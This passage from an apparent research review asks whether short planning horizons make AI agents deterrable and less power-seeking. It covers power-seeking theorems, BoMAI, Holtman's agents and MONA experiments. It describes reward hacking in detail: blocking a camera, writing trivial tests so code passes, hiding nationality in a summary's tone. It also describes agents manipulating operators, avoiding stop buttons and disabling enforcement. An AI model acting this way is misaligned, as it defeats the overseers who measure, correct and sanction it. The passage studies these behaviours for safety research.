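Thorstad thinks the theorems fall well short of showing that AI agents would try to disempower humanity. An agent can keep its options open without taking over anything. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. And power in Turner and colleagues' sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent trying to save the whales would also want.

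Thorstad also proposes replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything behind either door, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering Dreamland. Developers could then remove the danger by building one. One possible reply is that a sophisticated agent would notice that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, but this would mean that the number of states was never a good guide to what agents want. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply. The counts do seem to depend heavily on how a modeler divides the world into states, and they seem a poor substitute for probabilities.

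Another objection is that agents act on the goals they have. Suppose a person could help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If the values the person places on these four outcomes were shuffled, most arrangements would favor one of the crimes, but a decent person does not have the right arrangement just by luck. Thorstad expects that training could likewise make some arrangements much more probable than others. Turner and colleagues partly agree, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they warn that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

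These objections weaken one reason for shortening horizons, the claim that far-sighted agents are dangerous by default. They are weaker against an argument about a particular agent. If the firm rewards its trading agent for profit and the agent can profit by disabling enforcement, it has a reason to do so even if agents with most other goals would not.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original idea. Tarsney objects that the earlier theorems assume discounted sums of rewards and particular kinds of environment, and instead uses decision trees in which agents care only about the final outcome. In this model, power is useful for a wide range of goals. But without knowing an agent's goals, it is often impossible to tell which of its options gives it more power, so the result may be of little use for predicting behavior. It is more useful when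 an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

Tarsney's agents have no discount factor, so the analysis does not test short horizons directly. But its prediction of power-seeking is strongest for near-absolute power, which would presumably take many steps to acquire. If so, a short horizon removes the incentive to seek such power, except for an agent capable enough to gain it quickly.

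### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent designed to have no incentive to seek power. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0.

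In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe BoMAI, an agent that chooses its actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then all the rewards for that episode are final. BoMAI therefore has nothing to gain from power outside the room, which is what they mean by "unambitious".

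The agent also has to believe that this is how its rewards work. It might instead believe that its reward is whatever number is in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, nothing in the agent's experience contradicts this belief. An agent that holds it could try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory.

Cohen and colleagues respond by giving a lower initial probability to models of the world that use more memory during an episode. They assume that it takes extra memory to model how the outside world affects rewards while the episode runs. The agent should then settle on a model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as the memory penalty increases. The theorem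 sets no limit on how long this takes. The design is also far from practical, because the agent would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

BoMAI is unambitious because it considers only the rewards in its current episode, so a penalty that arrives after the episode can't deter it. This is an inference from the design, not one of its theorems. Suppose the operator asks for a trading strategy, uses it, and is fined a week later. Even if the agent predicted the fine exactly, the fine would not affect its choice, however large it was, because every reward for that episode was final before the operator left. Deducting the fine from the agent's rewards in a later episode doesn't help, since the agent gives those rewards no weight when it chooses its strategy.

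The operator can still punish the agent inside the room by giving it low rewards or opening the door early. If 50 steps remain and the agent expects a reward of 0.8 at each, opening the door takes away 40 in expected reward. On the last step, the agent can lose at most 1, which is the end-of-episode problem again. The operator can also punish only what the operator notices. Cohen and colleagues point out that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones.

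BoMAI's safety depends on isolation. A firm that connected a similar agent to a live market would lose this protection, and fines that arrived after the episode would still not affect the agent's choices.

### An agent that plans N steps ahead

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent that plans only N steps ahead but keeps acting indefinitely. At each step, the agent uses what it has learned to build a new model of the future from the present state. It then finds the best policy for the next N steps in that model and takes the policy's first action. The model is deliberately wrong in one respect, which is that everything in it ends after N steps.

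Holtman lists three benefits of limiting an agent's planning horizon to N steps. The agent never starts a plan to build capabilities that pay off only after more than N steps, so its actions are easier for people to oversee. Mistakes in the reward function about the distant future have no immediate effect on safety. And if people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness. Holtman argues for these benefits without testing them, and the first doesn't cover plans that also yield some reward within N steps.

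Holtman's agent has a moving horizon, which suits deterrence better than a sealed episode because it always covers a penalty that arrives within N steps. People could exploit the limited horizon in a fight with the agent, but fraudsters could exploit it too. A fraudster could offer the trading agent a deal whose costs come after N steps, and the agent would accept it.

Another of Holtman's designs has a stop button, and its agent plans in a model where pressing the button changes nothing. The agent therefore has no direct reason to keep people away from the button. Holtman adds that an agent might still do so for indirect reasons, for example as a first step toward coercing people. A threat to press the button would not deter the agent, because a sanction can deter only an agent that takes it into account, and such an agent can also look for ways to avoid it.

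### Risk-taking by agents with little to lose

A short horizon may also make agents take more risks. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents with a budget that rises and falls with their rewards. An agent that runs out has to stop. It has a form of limited liability, because it can never lose more than it has and someone else may have to deal with the rest of the damage.

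In one of their examples, an AI assistant must keep a person's satisfaction above zero or the person will end the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, which gains 1 for certain. It can give a moderate answer, which has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 20. Or it can give an extreme answer, which has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100. The moderate answer has the highest average gain, at 7 compared with 4.5 for the extreme one. But if satisfaction is at 10 and only one round is left, the assistant can lose at most 10 with either answer. The average gain is then 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extreme one.

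Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that agents with small enough budgets become risk-seeking as the end approaches. With a long horizon and a small budget, the same agents tend to avoid risk, because they would lose all later rewards if they ran out. With a large enough budget, they choose the action with the best average result. In another example, an agent chooses between a sure gain of 1 and a fair coin toss that wins or loses 10. It tosses the coin with one round left if its budget is below 8, but takes the sure gain with a hundred rounds left.

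An uncertain sanction is a gamble of this kind. Suppose the trading agent has only 5 and gets one chance to use its trick, which still earns 10 and carries a 50% chance of a fine of 40. Suppose also that the exchange decides immediately, so delay plays no role. If the exchange catches the agent, it can take only the 15 the agent then has. The expected loss is 7.5, which is less than the 10 earned, so the agent breaks the rule. Raising the fine to 4,000 would not change its choice.

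The loss of future income might still deter an agent with few assets. Suppose the agent honestly earns 1 a day, and that bankruptcy ends its trading. Breaking the rule then also brings a 50% chance of losing all the income within its horizon. The agent obeys only if it looks more than five days ahead. This adds a condition to the window for such an agent. Its horizon has to reach the sanction and also include enough future income to make bankruptcy costly, even if the fine is instant.

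A longer horizon would restore deterrence, but it could also lead the agent to consider long plans again. Raising the chance of detection strengthens deterrence without lengthening the horizon. An agent that gives no weight to future income obeys once that chance exceeds two-thirds.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding a safe alternative, since an agent that already expects to lose everything won't react to a harsher penalty. In their framework, such a reward can reliably prevent an unwanted outcome if the alternative and the harmful action have no possible outcomes in common. The assistant's request for more detail meets this condition because it never leaves the person dissatisfied. The exchange could similarly pay agents a rebate for a clean record, though a large rebate might be expensive.

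The exchange could also require a deposit of more than 5. If the agent counted losing the deposit as a loss, the original fine of 40 would again deter the agent at a 50% chance of detection. These calculations follow Jarne Ornia and colleagues in assuming a perfectly rational agent that knows the odds and has a single kind of resource.

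## Studies of swift and delayed punishment in people

So far, the case for fast sanctions rests on theory. Studies of the timing of punishment in people have had mixed results, partly because delay can affect an offender in at least four ways.

### Discounting, learning, dread and inference

The window model includes only discounting. Delay could also weaken learning, as Beccaria thought, and early experiments on children suggested the same. But as Dušek and Traxler note, those experiments typically used delays of seconds, which are much shorter than the delays in any court.

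Dread has the opposite effect, because waiting for a punishment is unpleasant and can make the whole experience worse. Jaynes and Wilson (2022), in *Dreading delayed punishment*, asked young adults about hypothetical sanctions that varied in kind, severity and date. Most answers showed a strong preference for immediate punishment, though a weaker one for financial penalties. This fits Nagin's point that swiftness has an ambiguous effect even in theory, except for fines. Prison is a further complication because people experience it over a long period, so it has no single date.

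A little dread is enough to outweigh discounting. Suppose a penalty of size S is certain to arrive after d days, and each day of waiting costs the offender w. The total cost, seen from today, is

γ^d × S + w × (1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ)

This rises with the delay whenever w is greater than (1 − γ) × S. Mastrobuoni and Rivers estimated an annual discount factor of 0.74 for Italian offenders, which makes 1 − γ about 0.0008 per day. So if a day of waiting is at least a thousandth as bad as the punishment, the offender would prefer to be punished sooner, and a slow court would deter that person slightly more than a fast one.

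Finally, offenders may infer from the speed of a punishment how efficient the authority is and how likely it is to catch their next offense. A fine that arrives the next day suggests that they are more likely to be caught again than one that arrives after three months.

Discounting and dread can influence people who have never been punished, as long as they think about the penalty beforehand. People can learn from a penalty, or draw conclusions from its timing, only after they have received one. Criminologists call the effect of a threat general deterrence and the effect of having been punished specific deterrence. The window concerns threats, but the most careful study of timing was of people who had already been punished.

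### Speeding tickets in a Czech town

In 2014, the town of Říčany, near Prague, installed speed cameras on five commuter roads. The cameras record every passing car, speeding or not, so Dušek and Traxler could compare how fast the same car went before and after its owner received a ticket. Most tickets carried a fine of about $40, which did not increase for repeat offenders.

The delays had two sources. The first was a backlog, which arose because the town recorded offenses before the police had approved the cameras and later had too few staff to send all the tickets. Some tickets therefore went out within days and others took up to three months, for reasons unrelated to the driver. The second source was random ordering. From October 2015, Dušek and Traxler had the town's software shuffle each day's offenses to determine which tickets went out within four days and which waited, typically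 for two to four weeks. The backlog provided 14,250 tickets and the random ordering another 11,250.

Tickets reduced the chance that a car was speeding on a given trip by 34 to 44%, and the improvement lasted at least the 24 weeks the study covered. But how soon the ticket was sent made little difference. In the backlog sample, a ticket sent between five days and four weeks after the offense reduced the share of trips above the limit by 10.8 percentage points, from 24.8%. Tickets that took up to 16 weeks had an effect within one point of that. In the randomized sample, the reduction was 8.2 points, and sending the ticket within four days added about 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. The few very fast tickets in the backlog sample seemed to work slightly better, but the randomized sample, which had many more of them, did not confirm this.

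Most experts expected a different result. Dušek and Traxler surveyed economists and criminologists who had published on crime, and about 200 of them predicted the results. After being told that a ticket sent after one to two weeks reduced speeding by 10 points, they predicted, on average, reductions of 15.6 points for a ticket sent within four days and 6.6 points for one sent after four to eight weeks. The standard errors for these comparisons are about 0.6 points, so the study was large enough to detect differences of that size. In the same survey, 48% said that swiftness plays a major role in deterrence, although 35% knew of no evidence on the question and another 22% called the evidence scarce.

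Delay did affect whether people paid on time. When tickets were sent between five days and four weeks after the offense, owners paid 72.2% of them by the deadline, 15 days after delivery. For tickets sent later, the rate was 5 to 7 percentage points lower, a relative fall of 7 to 9%. Sending tickets the day after the offense may have raised the rate by about 4 points, but the evidence is weak. The experts' predictions about payment were much closer to the results.

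Dušek and Traxler think owners took a late ticket as a sign that the town would be slow to pursue unpaid fines. The town also had only a year from the offense to collect the money, so a late ticket left it less time. If that deadline explained the drop in payment, payment would have kept falling as the delay grew, but it dropped after about three weeks and then stayed roughly level. Dušek and Traxler's explanation can also explain why driving did not depend on the delay. Owners learn from any ticket that the cameras work, whenever it arrives, but they learn little from it about what happens to people who don't pay.

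The study provides less evidence about how delay affects the threat of punishment. For a late ticket to weaken the threat of the next one, the driver would have to expect the next one to be late too and care about a few months' delay in a $40 fine. Even strong impatience might not show up in the results. Many economists model people as present-biased, meaning that they discount everything that is not immediate by the same extra factor. That factor applies equally to a fine tomorrow and a fine in three months, so it cannot make the earlier fine a better deterrent. Dread of the ticket probably had little effect either, because some drivers may not have known they had committed an offense until it arrived.

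Swift tickets still had a practical advantage. Drivers slowed down as soon as they got a ticket, so sending it twelve weeks earlier meant twelve more weeks of slower driving. An artificial agent that changes its behavior after its first penalty would also change sooner if penalized sooner, and it can do far more than a driver can before the penalty arrives. If the trading agent placed one illegal order a minute, it would place ten before a sanction that arrived after ten minutes, and 3,900 before one that arrived after ten trading days.

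### A cheating game with delayed penalties

In *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2021) varied the delay of a penalty in a laboratory while keeping its size and probability constant. In each round, 296 participants guessed which of 32 cards a computer had drawn. A correct guess earned 10 points and a wrong one earned 4. On four occasions they could cheat, which guaranteed the 10 points but took money from a donation to charity. An investigation caught cheaters 25% of the time, and those caught lost 10 points and had to sit out a round, which included a one-minute wait.

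The experiment varied both when cheaters learned whether they had been caught and when the penalty followed.

| Result of the investigation | Penalty | Total delay | Share of opportunities used to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | In the next round | None | 38.2% |
| Immediate | Two rounds later than that | 2 rounds | 53.2% |
| After two rounds | Right after the result | 2 rounds | 50.4% |
| After two rounds | Two rounds later than that | 4 rounds | 37.5% |

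Participants cheated most when the total delay was intermediate, and the pattern was similar among those who had already cheated once. Cheating would have risen steadily with the delay if discounting were the main influence, or fallen steadily if dread were. Buckenmaier and colleagues mention one theory that is compatible with the result, though they did not design the experiment to test it. In this theory, people adjust to an expected loss while they wait for it, so a penalty at an intermediate date can hurt least.

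In the version published in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty*, Buckenmaier and colleagues again report that immediate punishment and the longest delay deterred best. In a 2018 draft, they described the same data in terms of no delay, a short delay and a long delay, which makes the finding sound more general than it is. The longest delay always came with a late result from the investigation, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the wait or the uncertainty kept people honest.

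There are other reasons for caution. Each condition had only 66 to 85 participants, and some of the differences were only marginally significant. When Buckenmaier and colleagues analyzed women and men separately, the effects were significant only for women. Everyone received their money at the end of a session of about 45 minutes, so delaying the punishment delayed the missed round but not the loss of money.

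The incentives also limit what can be inferred from the experiment about artificial planners. The penalty, including the missed round, amounted to about 14.2 points, so cheating was worth 10 − 0.25 × 14.2, or about 6.5 points on average, while an honest guess was worth about 4.2. Participants who didn't cheat must have disliked the risk, cared about the charity or had some other reason to be honest. A program that maximized its expected points would have cheated at every opportunity in all four conditions, and if it discounted the future, a longer delay would have made cheating even more attractive.

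### Slow courts and crime rates

Evidence from courts covers more serious offenses but is harder to interpret. In *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues studied 41 police areas in England and Wales from 1994 to 2008. They measured certainty by the share of crimes that the police detected, severity by the average prison sentence, and swiftness by the average number of days from the offense to the end of court proceedings. For theft, that average was 104 days.

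A 1% longer wait was associated with 0.07% more theft the following year, or 0.05% more in a second model that corrects for the possibility that crime itself affects detection. The wait had no significant effect on burglary or violence. On these estimates, halving the wait for theft cases would be associated with 3 to 5% less theft, and raising the detection rate by a tenth, from about 22% to 24%, with 2 to 3% less. An area might therefore benefit about as much from slightly better detection as from much faster courts.

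The effect of waiting is small, but larger than one would expect from discounting. In Becker's model with discounting, a lower chance of detection and a longer wait both weaken deterrence by reducing the discounted expected penalty, so the two estimates can be compared. For discounting to explain the whole effect, thieves would need an annual discount factor of about 0.33, or 0.55 using the second model, both well below the Italian estimate of 0.74.

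The results could also have explanations other than deterrence. Faster convictions put some thieves in prison sooner, so they have less time to steal. More theft could also overload the courts and lengthen the wait. Abramovaite and colleagues treat waiting times as independent of the crime rate, partly because many delays come from court administration and absent witnesses, but a lasting rise in theft could still affect both. They also tested nine relationships at once, which increases the risk of a false positive, though their results held after a fairly lenient correction for this.

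Studies elsewhere disagree with each other. Zettler, Morris and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the celerity of arrest on 3-year recidivism patterns*, compared similar defendants and found that those arrested sooner after the offense were less likely to be arrested again. The effect was small and diminished beyond thirty days. Dušek and Traxler cite research by Pellegrina that linked slower courts to more crime across Italian regions. They also cite Andersen's study of young offenders in Denmark, in which a shorter time from charge to imprisonment led to more reoffending. But the faster process also changed the offenders' ages at imprisonment and release, so it is hard to tell what caused the increase.

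### Hawaii's probation program

Supporters of swift punishment often cite HOPE (Hawaii Opportunity Probation with Enforcement), a program that Judge Steven Alm started in 2004 for drug offenders and others at high risk of reoffending. Each detected violation, such as drug use or a missed appointment, led to immediate punishment, typically several days in jail. According to Buckenmaier and colleagues, a first pilot reduced drug use, crime and imprisonment, and saved the government about $6,000 per participant a year.

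Dušek and Traxler point out that HOPE changed the certainty and severity of punishment along with its swiftness, so even a clear success could not show that swiftness was responsible. They add that later trials of similar programs failed to replicate the results from Hawaii.

A rough calculation suggests that little of the benefit may come from speed. If a probation office went from punishing one violation in ten after six months to punishing nine in ten the next day, the higher certainty would make the expected penalty nine times as large. The earlier date would make each penalty count for about 16% more to someone with an annual discount factor of 0.74. If such a program worked, discounting would explain only a small part of its success, although speed might also help people learn or convince them that the office is serious.

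The failed replications do not show that swiftness is useless either, because those programs also changed several things at once. Nagin describes a randomized trial on unpaid fines that has the same problem. People threatened with imminent jail were much more likely to pay, even though the jail time would have been short. The threat was both imminent and very likely to be carried out, and Nagin treats the result mainly as evidence for the effect of certainty.

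### How much offenders discount the future

The average discount factor was 0.74, but it varied widely between people. Mastrobuoni and Rivers estimated 0.66 for immigrants, 0.70 for drug offenders, 0.92 for people who had organized prostitution and 0.99 for the most educated prisoners. A one-year delay would reduce the weight of a penalty by about a third for immigrants and by 1% for the most educated prisoners. A designer who chose a delay based on the average would fail to deter the least patient.

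These estimates come from how people respond to longer sentences rather than delayed ones. If prisoners get used to prison, the later years of a sentence would deter less for that reason alone, which would look much like discounting. Everyone in the sample also had a conviction, and such people may be less patient than others.

Surveys about drunk driving have had mixed results. *Hyperbolic Time Discounting, Offender Time Preferences and Deterrence* asked people about consequences at dates from "tonight" to ten years away. Their answers fitted hyperbolic discounting, which left no window in the trading example with a ten-day fine. In an earlier survey of 252 students at the University of Arizona, the certainty and severity of a penalty predicted whether they would drink and drive, but its swiftness did not. Severity mattered less to students who focused more on the present, as expected if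 they discounted a long punishment more heavily.

Buckenmaier and colleagues cite consistent evidence that people discount losses less than gains, and mixed evidence on whether they discount losses at all. A similar difference in an agent would make the window much wider. If the trading agent had a daily factor of 0.99 for losses and 0.9 for gains, it would give a ten-day fine 90% of its full weight, yet it would turn down almost any plan whose gains were a hundred days away. The standard objective in reinforcement learning has only one γ, so a designer would have to build in the difference. But a long plan to avoid a distant loss, such as being shut down, would appeal to this agent more than to one with a γ of 0.9 for everything.

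### What carries over to an artificial planner

Discounting carries over most directly to AI agents, but the human discount factors do not. Even impatient offenders, with an annual factor of 0.74, have a daily factor of about 0.9992, far above the upper limit of 0.955 in the trading example. A three-month delay hardly changes the weight of a fine for them, but it reduces that weight by more than 99% for an agent with a daily γ of 0.945. The lack of an effect in Říčany is therefore not evidence for or against fast sanctions for a short-sighted agent, because no one in these studies had a horizon anywhere near that short.

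An agent that learns by trial and error may have trouble working out which action caused a penalty if the penalty arrives thousands of actions later. A planner doesn't have this problem if it already knows the rule, or if it receives a notice identifying the violation and can understand it. The Czech tickets gave the day, time and place of the offense, which may be why drivers could learn as much from a late ticket as from an early one. The Czech result doesn't show how well language-model agents use such notices.

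A planner that loses nothing by waiting has no obvious counterpart to dread. A designer could create one, for instance by having the exchange freeze part of the agent's capital during an investigation. For an agent with a γ of 0.945, the freeze would have to cost at least 5.5% of the fine per day to offset discounting. An agent with a hard cut-off would count only the part of this cost that falls within its horizon.

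The speed of a fine could influence any agent that uses it to judge how good the enforcement is, including one that doesn't discount at all. Suppose the trading agent thinks the exchange is equally likely to be competent or careless. A competent exchange catches 60% of violations and fines 80% of those within a day, while a careless one catches 20% and fines 10% of those within a day. If the agent breaks a rule and is fined within a day, it should think there is a 96% chance that the exchange is competent. If the fine comes later, that chance is only 40%. The agent would then expect a 58% chance of being caught next time after a fast fine, and 36% after a slow one. If breaking the rule gains it 10 and the fine is 25, it would obey after the fast fine and break the rule again after the slow one.

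In Říčany, this kind of inference seemed to affect whether people paid their fines but not how they drove. It should also matter less as an agent gains experience. Once the agent knows the detection rate from published statistics or from other copies of itself, the speed of a fine gives it no further information about its chance of being caught.

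## Experiments that varied how far ahead an agent was optimised

Researchers can set how far ahead an artificial agent looks and observe what changes as that horizon grows, whereas they can only estimate the horizon of a driver or a thief. Google DeepMind's work on MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) comes closest to testing the window. In its simplest form, MONA trains an agent only on the reward for its next action.

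The experiments aim to prevent reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step cheats from multi-step ones. A chatbot that flatters its user needs only one step. An agent that blinds a sensor now so that it can collect undeserved rewards later needs at least two, and the first step earns no reward by itself. A multi-step cheat is therefore a small example of a long plan, and an agent optimised over a short horizon should have little reason to attempt it.

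### Borrowing foresight from an overseer

An agent that counted only its next reward would also neglect most useful work. MONA therefore adds an overseer, a person or another AI model, to judge how much each action improves the task's chances of success. This judgment, called approval, is part of the agent's immediate reward, so the agent can learn to take a step that pays off much later, provided the overseer recognises its value.

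The overseer does not have to recognize that blinding the sensor is a cheat. If the action merely looks pointless, the overseer gives it little approval, and the agent gets no credit for the rewards the action would bring later.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version with an adjustable horizon of M steps. At step i, the agent acts so as to maximize

E[r(i) + γ × r(i+1) + … + γ^M × r(i+M) + A(i+M+1)]

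where r(j) is the ordinary reward at step j, A is the overseer's approval and E is the expected value. In words, the agent counts actual rewards over the next M steps, and the overseer's forecast replaces everything after that. (Read literally, the formula includes M + 1 rewards, whereas the experiments use M = 1 for an agent that counts only one.) If M covers the whole episode, the method amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

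An agent with a short horizon can still be useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a one-step agent behaves optimally if the forecast is perfect, and that with an expert's forecast it does at least as well as the expert. But it misses strategies whose merit the overseer cannot see. Their example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, doubts the example because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, thought a team of experts debating the move might have approved it.

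### Failure, success and cheating in a small grid

The clearest results come from Camera Dropbox, a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The designers want it to push in only one box, so the episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. The agent can cheat by first blocking the camera's view with one box, which lets it push both into the hole.

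The step penalty is too small to prevent this. Even an agent that took all 50 steps to cheat would earn 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while the intended behavior earns less than 1. An agent that counts every reward should therefore cheat whenever it can.

Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's forecast on how promising each position is for an agent that pushes in only one box. They then computed what agents with horizons from 1 to 50 steps would do from different starting positions. These agents give equal weight to all rewards within their horizon and ignore any beyond it, and the horizon moves forward with each step.

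An agent with too short a horizon and too poor a forecast fails to push in any box. With a longer horizon it pushes in one, as intended, and with a still longer one it blocks the camera and pushes in both. Suppose, for illustration, that from some starting position the intended push takes 6 steps and the full cheat takes 20. Without a forecast, an agent with a horizon under 6 steps counts only the step penalty, one with a horizon of 6 to 19 also counts the reward for one box, and one with a horizon of 20 or more counts the rewards for both. Farquhar and colleagues chart the shares of the three outcomes but do not give the exact horizons at which the outcome changes. The changes are gradual because the number of steps needed depends on where the agent and the boxes start.

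The quality of the forecast mainly affects the lower end of the safe range. With an accurate forecast, an agent that counts a single step can do the task. Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the forecast, with a standard deviation of up to 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box. The agent then needed a longer horizon to succeed, presumably because it could no longer rely on the forecast and had to look far enough ahead to include the actual reward. Very large errors also led to more cheating than having no forecast. Noise therefore seems to narrow the safe range at both ends, though even with large errors some horizons still gave good performance without cheating.

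The longest safe horizon depends on how long the cheat takes. In a variation with four partly see-through boxes, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, depending on the version. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it cheated. The hard cut-off model predicts this, because delaying the reward for a long plan raises the longest safe horizon. A larger grid made both the task and the cheat take longer, and the pattern stayed much the same. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers will not normally know how many steps a cheat takes and will have to guess conservatively.

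Lindner gave Filan a rule for making that guess. Designers should choose the longest step in which they don't think the model could cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan they couldn't recover from. The rule sets only an upper limit on the horizon and doesn't address whether it is long enough for the agent to heed a penalty.

### What the grid leaves untested

Camera Dropbox doesn't include a sanction. The camera ends the episode after the first box, but this happens when the agent behaves as intended, and the agent isn't penalised for blocking the camera. The safe range therefore starts at the horizon where the agent becomes competent, rather than where it starts to heed a fine, as the window does. The experiment supports only half of the idea, that a horizon can be long enough for useful work and too short for a particular cheat.

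A small change would let the experiment test the other half. The experimenters could impose a penalty of 2 some steps after the agent blocks the camera, and keep the episode running until the penalty arrives. In the illustration above, suppose the agent blocks the camera at step 8. If the penalty arrives 10 steps later, at step 18, any agent that looks far enough ahead to see the second box also sees the penalty and should not cheat. If it arrives 30 steps later, at step 38, agents with horizons from 20 to 30 should cheat. An agent with a horizon of 31 or more should not, because the penalty is within its horizon when it is about to block the camera. Varying the delay and the horizon together would show whether actual learning programs follow this pattern.

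Less foresight also doesn't guarantee less cheating. Farquhar and colleagues give a toy problem in which a one-step agent earns a total of 91 and a two-step agent earns −91, because the option that looks better over two steps turns out badly on the third. A short-sighted agent can also stumble into a long cheat if the first steps happen to bring early rewards, as the trading agent would start its hidden reserve for a small daily income. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than a deliberate search for cheats, which seems right if the accidents are rare but is less reassuring if someone else arranges the early rewards.

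### Repeating the result with learning programs

Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on the grid from the main experiment, where the agents had not learned by trial and error. They found the same contrast between a one-step horizon and ordinary training. In one run, they started with a network that always cheated, and MONA trained the cheating out of it in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behavior from scratch. This suggests that the short horizon removes the incentive to cheat, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering how.

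*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the size of the difference, using data the DeepMind team released. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training with a perfect forecast, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

Heath then replaced the perfect forecast with simple statistical models trained on examples to predict good and bad behavior. The best of these agents never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. The training runs were also very short, at 768 to 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. Heath tried only horizons of 1 and 4 and left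 a wider comparison to later research, so these results don't show whether the same range of horizons stays safe when the overseer has to learn its forecasts.

### Two tasks for a language model

Farquhar and colleagues tested the same idea on Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, in two tasks with two steps each. Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores and differed only in whether the score for the second step could influence what the model learned to do in the first.

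In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

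In the other task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers biased the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training scored above this limit. It had learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone, and its decisions changed when the researchers swapped the nationality in an application. The model trained with MONA scored roughly at the limit.

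These tasks compare only a horizon of one step with a horizon of two, so they cannot reveal a safe range of intermediate horizons. The scoring may also have helped MONA in the programming task. The scorer, another language model, was told to judge whether tests were correct, and ten copies of an easy test are all correct. But Lindner told Filan that it probably also gave more thorough tests higher scores. A short horizon removes the agent's incentive to write easy tests, but the agent still needs a slight incentive to write good ones.

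A third experiment found no effect of the horizon. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected agents trained on the whole series to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. These agents tried several ways of coordinating, such as hinting at their limits in the size of their first bids, but then went back to bidding up to their limits, as agents trained on one auction at a time did. The researchers blame the training setup, which was more complicated than in the other tasks. Still, this was the experiment most like a market, and it does not support the idea that a shorter horizon prevents collusion.

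### How later rewards get past the cut-off

When M is greater than 1, rewards beyond the cut-off can still affect what the agent does now, because an agent with a moving horizon may take its own later choices into account.

Suppose the trading agent counts only today's and tomorrow's gains and losses, and its trick now takes two days. It spends 1 today placing false orders and earns 10 by selling tomorrow. The exchange fines only completed tricks, and the expected fine of 20 arrives the day after the sale. Today the fine is beyond the agent's horizon, so the trick appears to earn 9. But tomorrow the fine will be within its horizon, and the agent will refuse to sell. If it can predict this, it has no reason to spend the 1 today, so the fine deters it despite being outside its current horizon.

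This effect won't always help. A large payoff on the third day could lead tomorrow's agent to abandon honest work that today's agent was counting on, making that work look worse today. Farquhar and colleagues call the effect hard to predict, though they expect it to be more benign than optimizing for later rewards directly. The main grid experiment doesn't measure it, because each agent planned as though its later choices would also stop at the original cut-off.

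Later rewards can also influence a one-step agent through the forecast used to approve its actions. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried computing approval from a simulated outcome. A fixed copy of the language model made the loan decision from each summary, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. Although the agent was optimised for only one step, it soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, because the tone swayed the fixed model's decisions. Whoever provides the forecast must therefore judge whether a plan seems good, without checking what score it would actually get.

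A very good forecaster can cause the same problem without any simulation. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market, where people bet on the result. The traders might notice the hidden signal in a summary and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the cheat without understanding it. Filan and Lindner agreed that the danger arises when a forecaster can tell that a plan will score well but not that it does so for a bad reason. Lindner thought this partial understanding was less likely than either full understanding or none.

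### Charging a fine before it arrives

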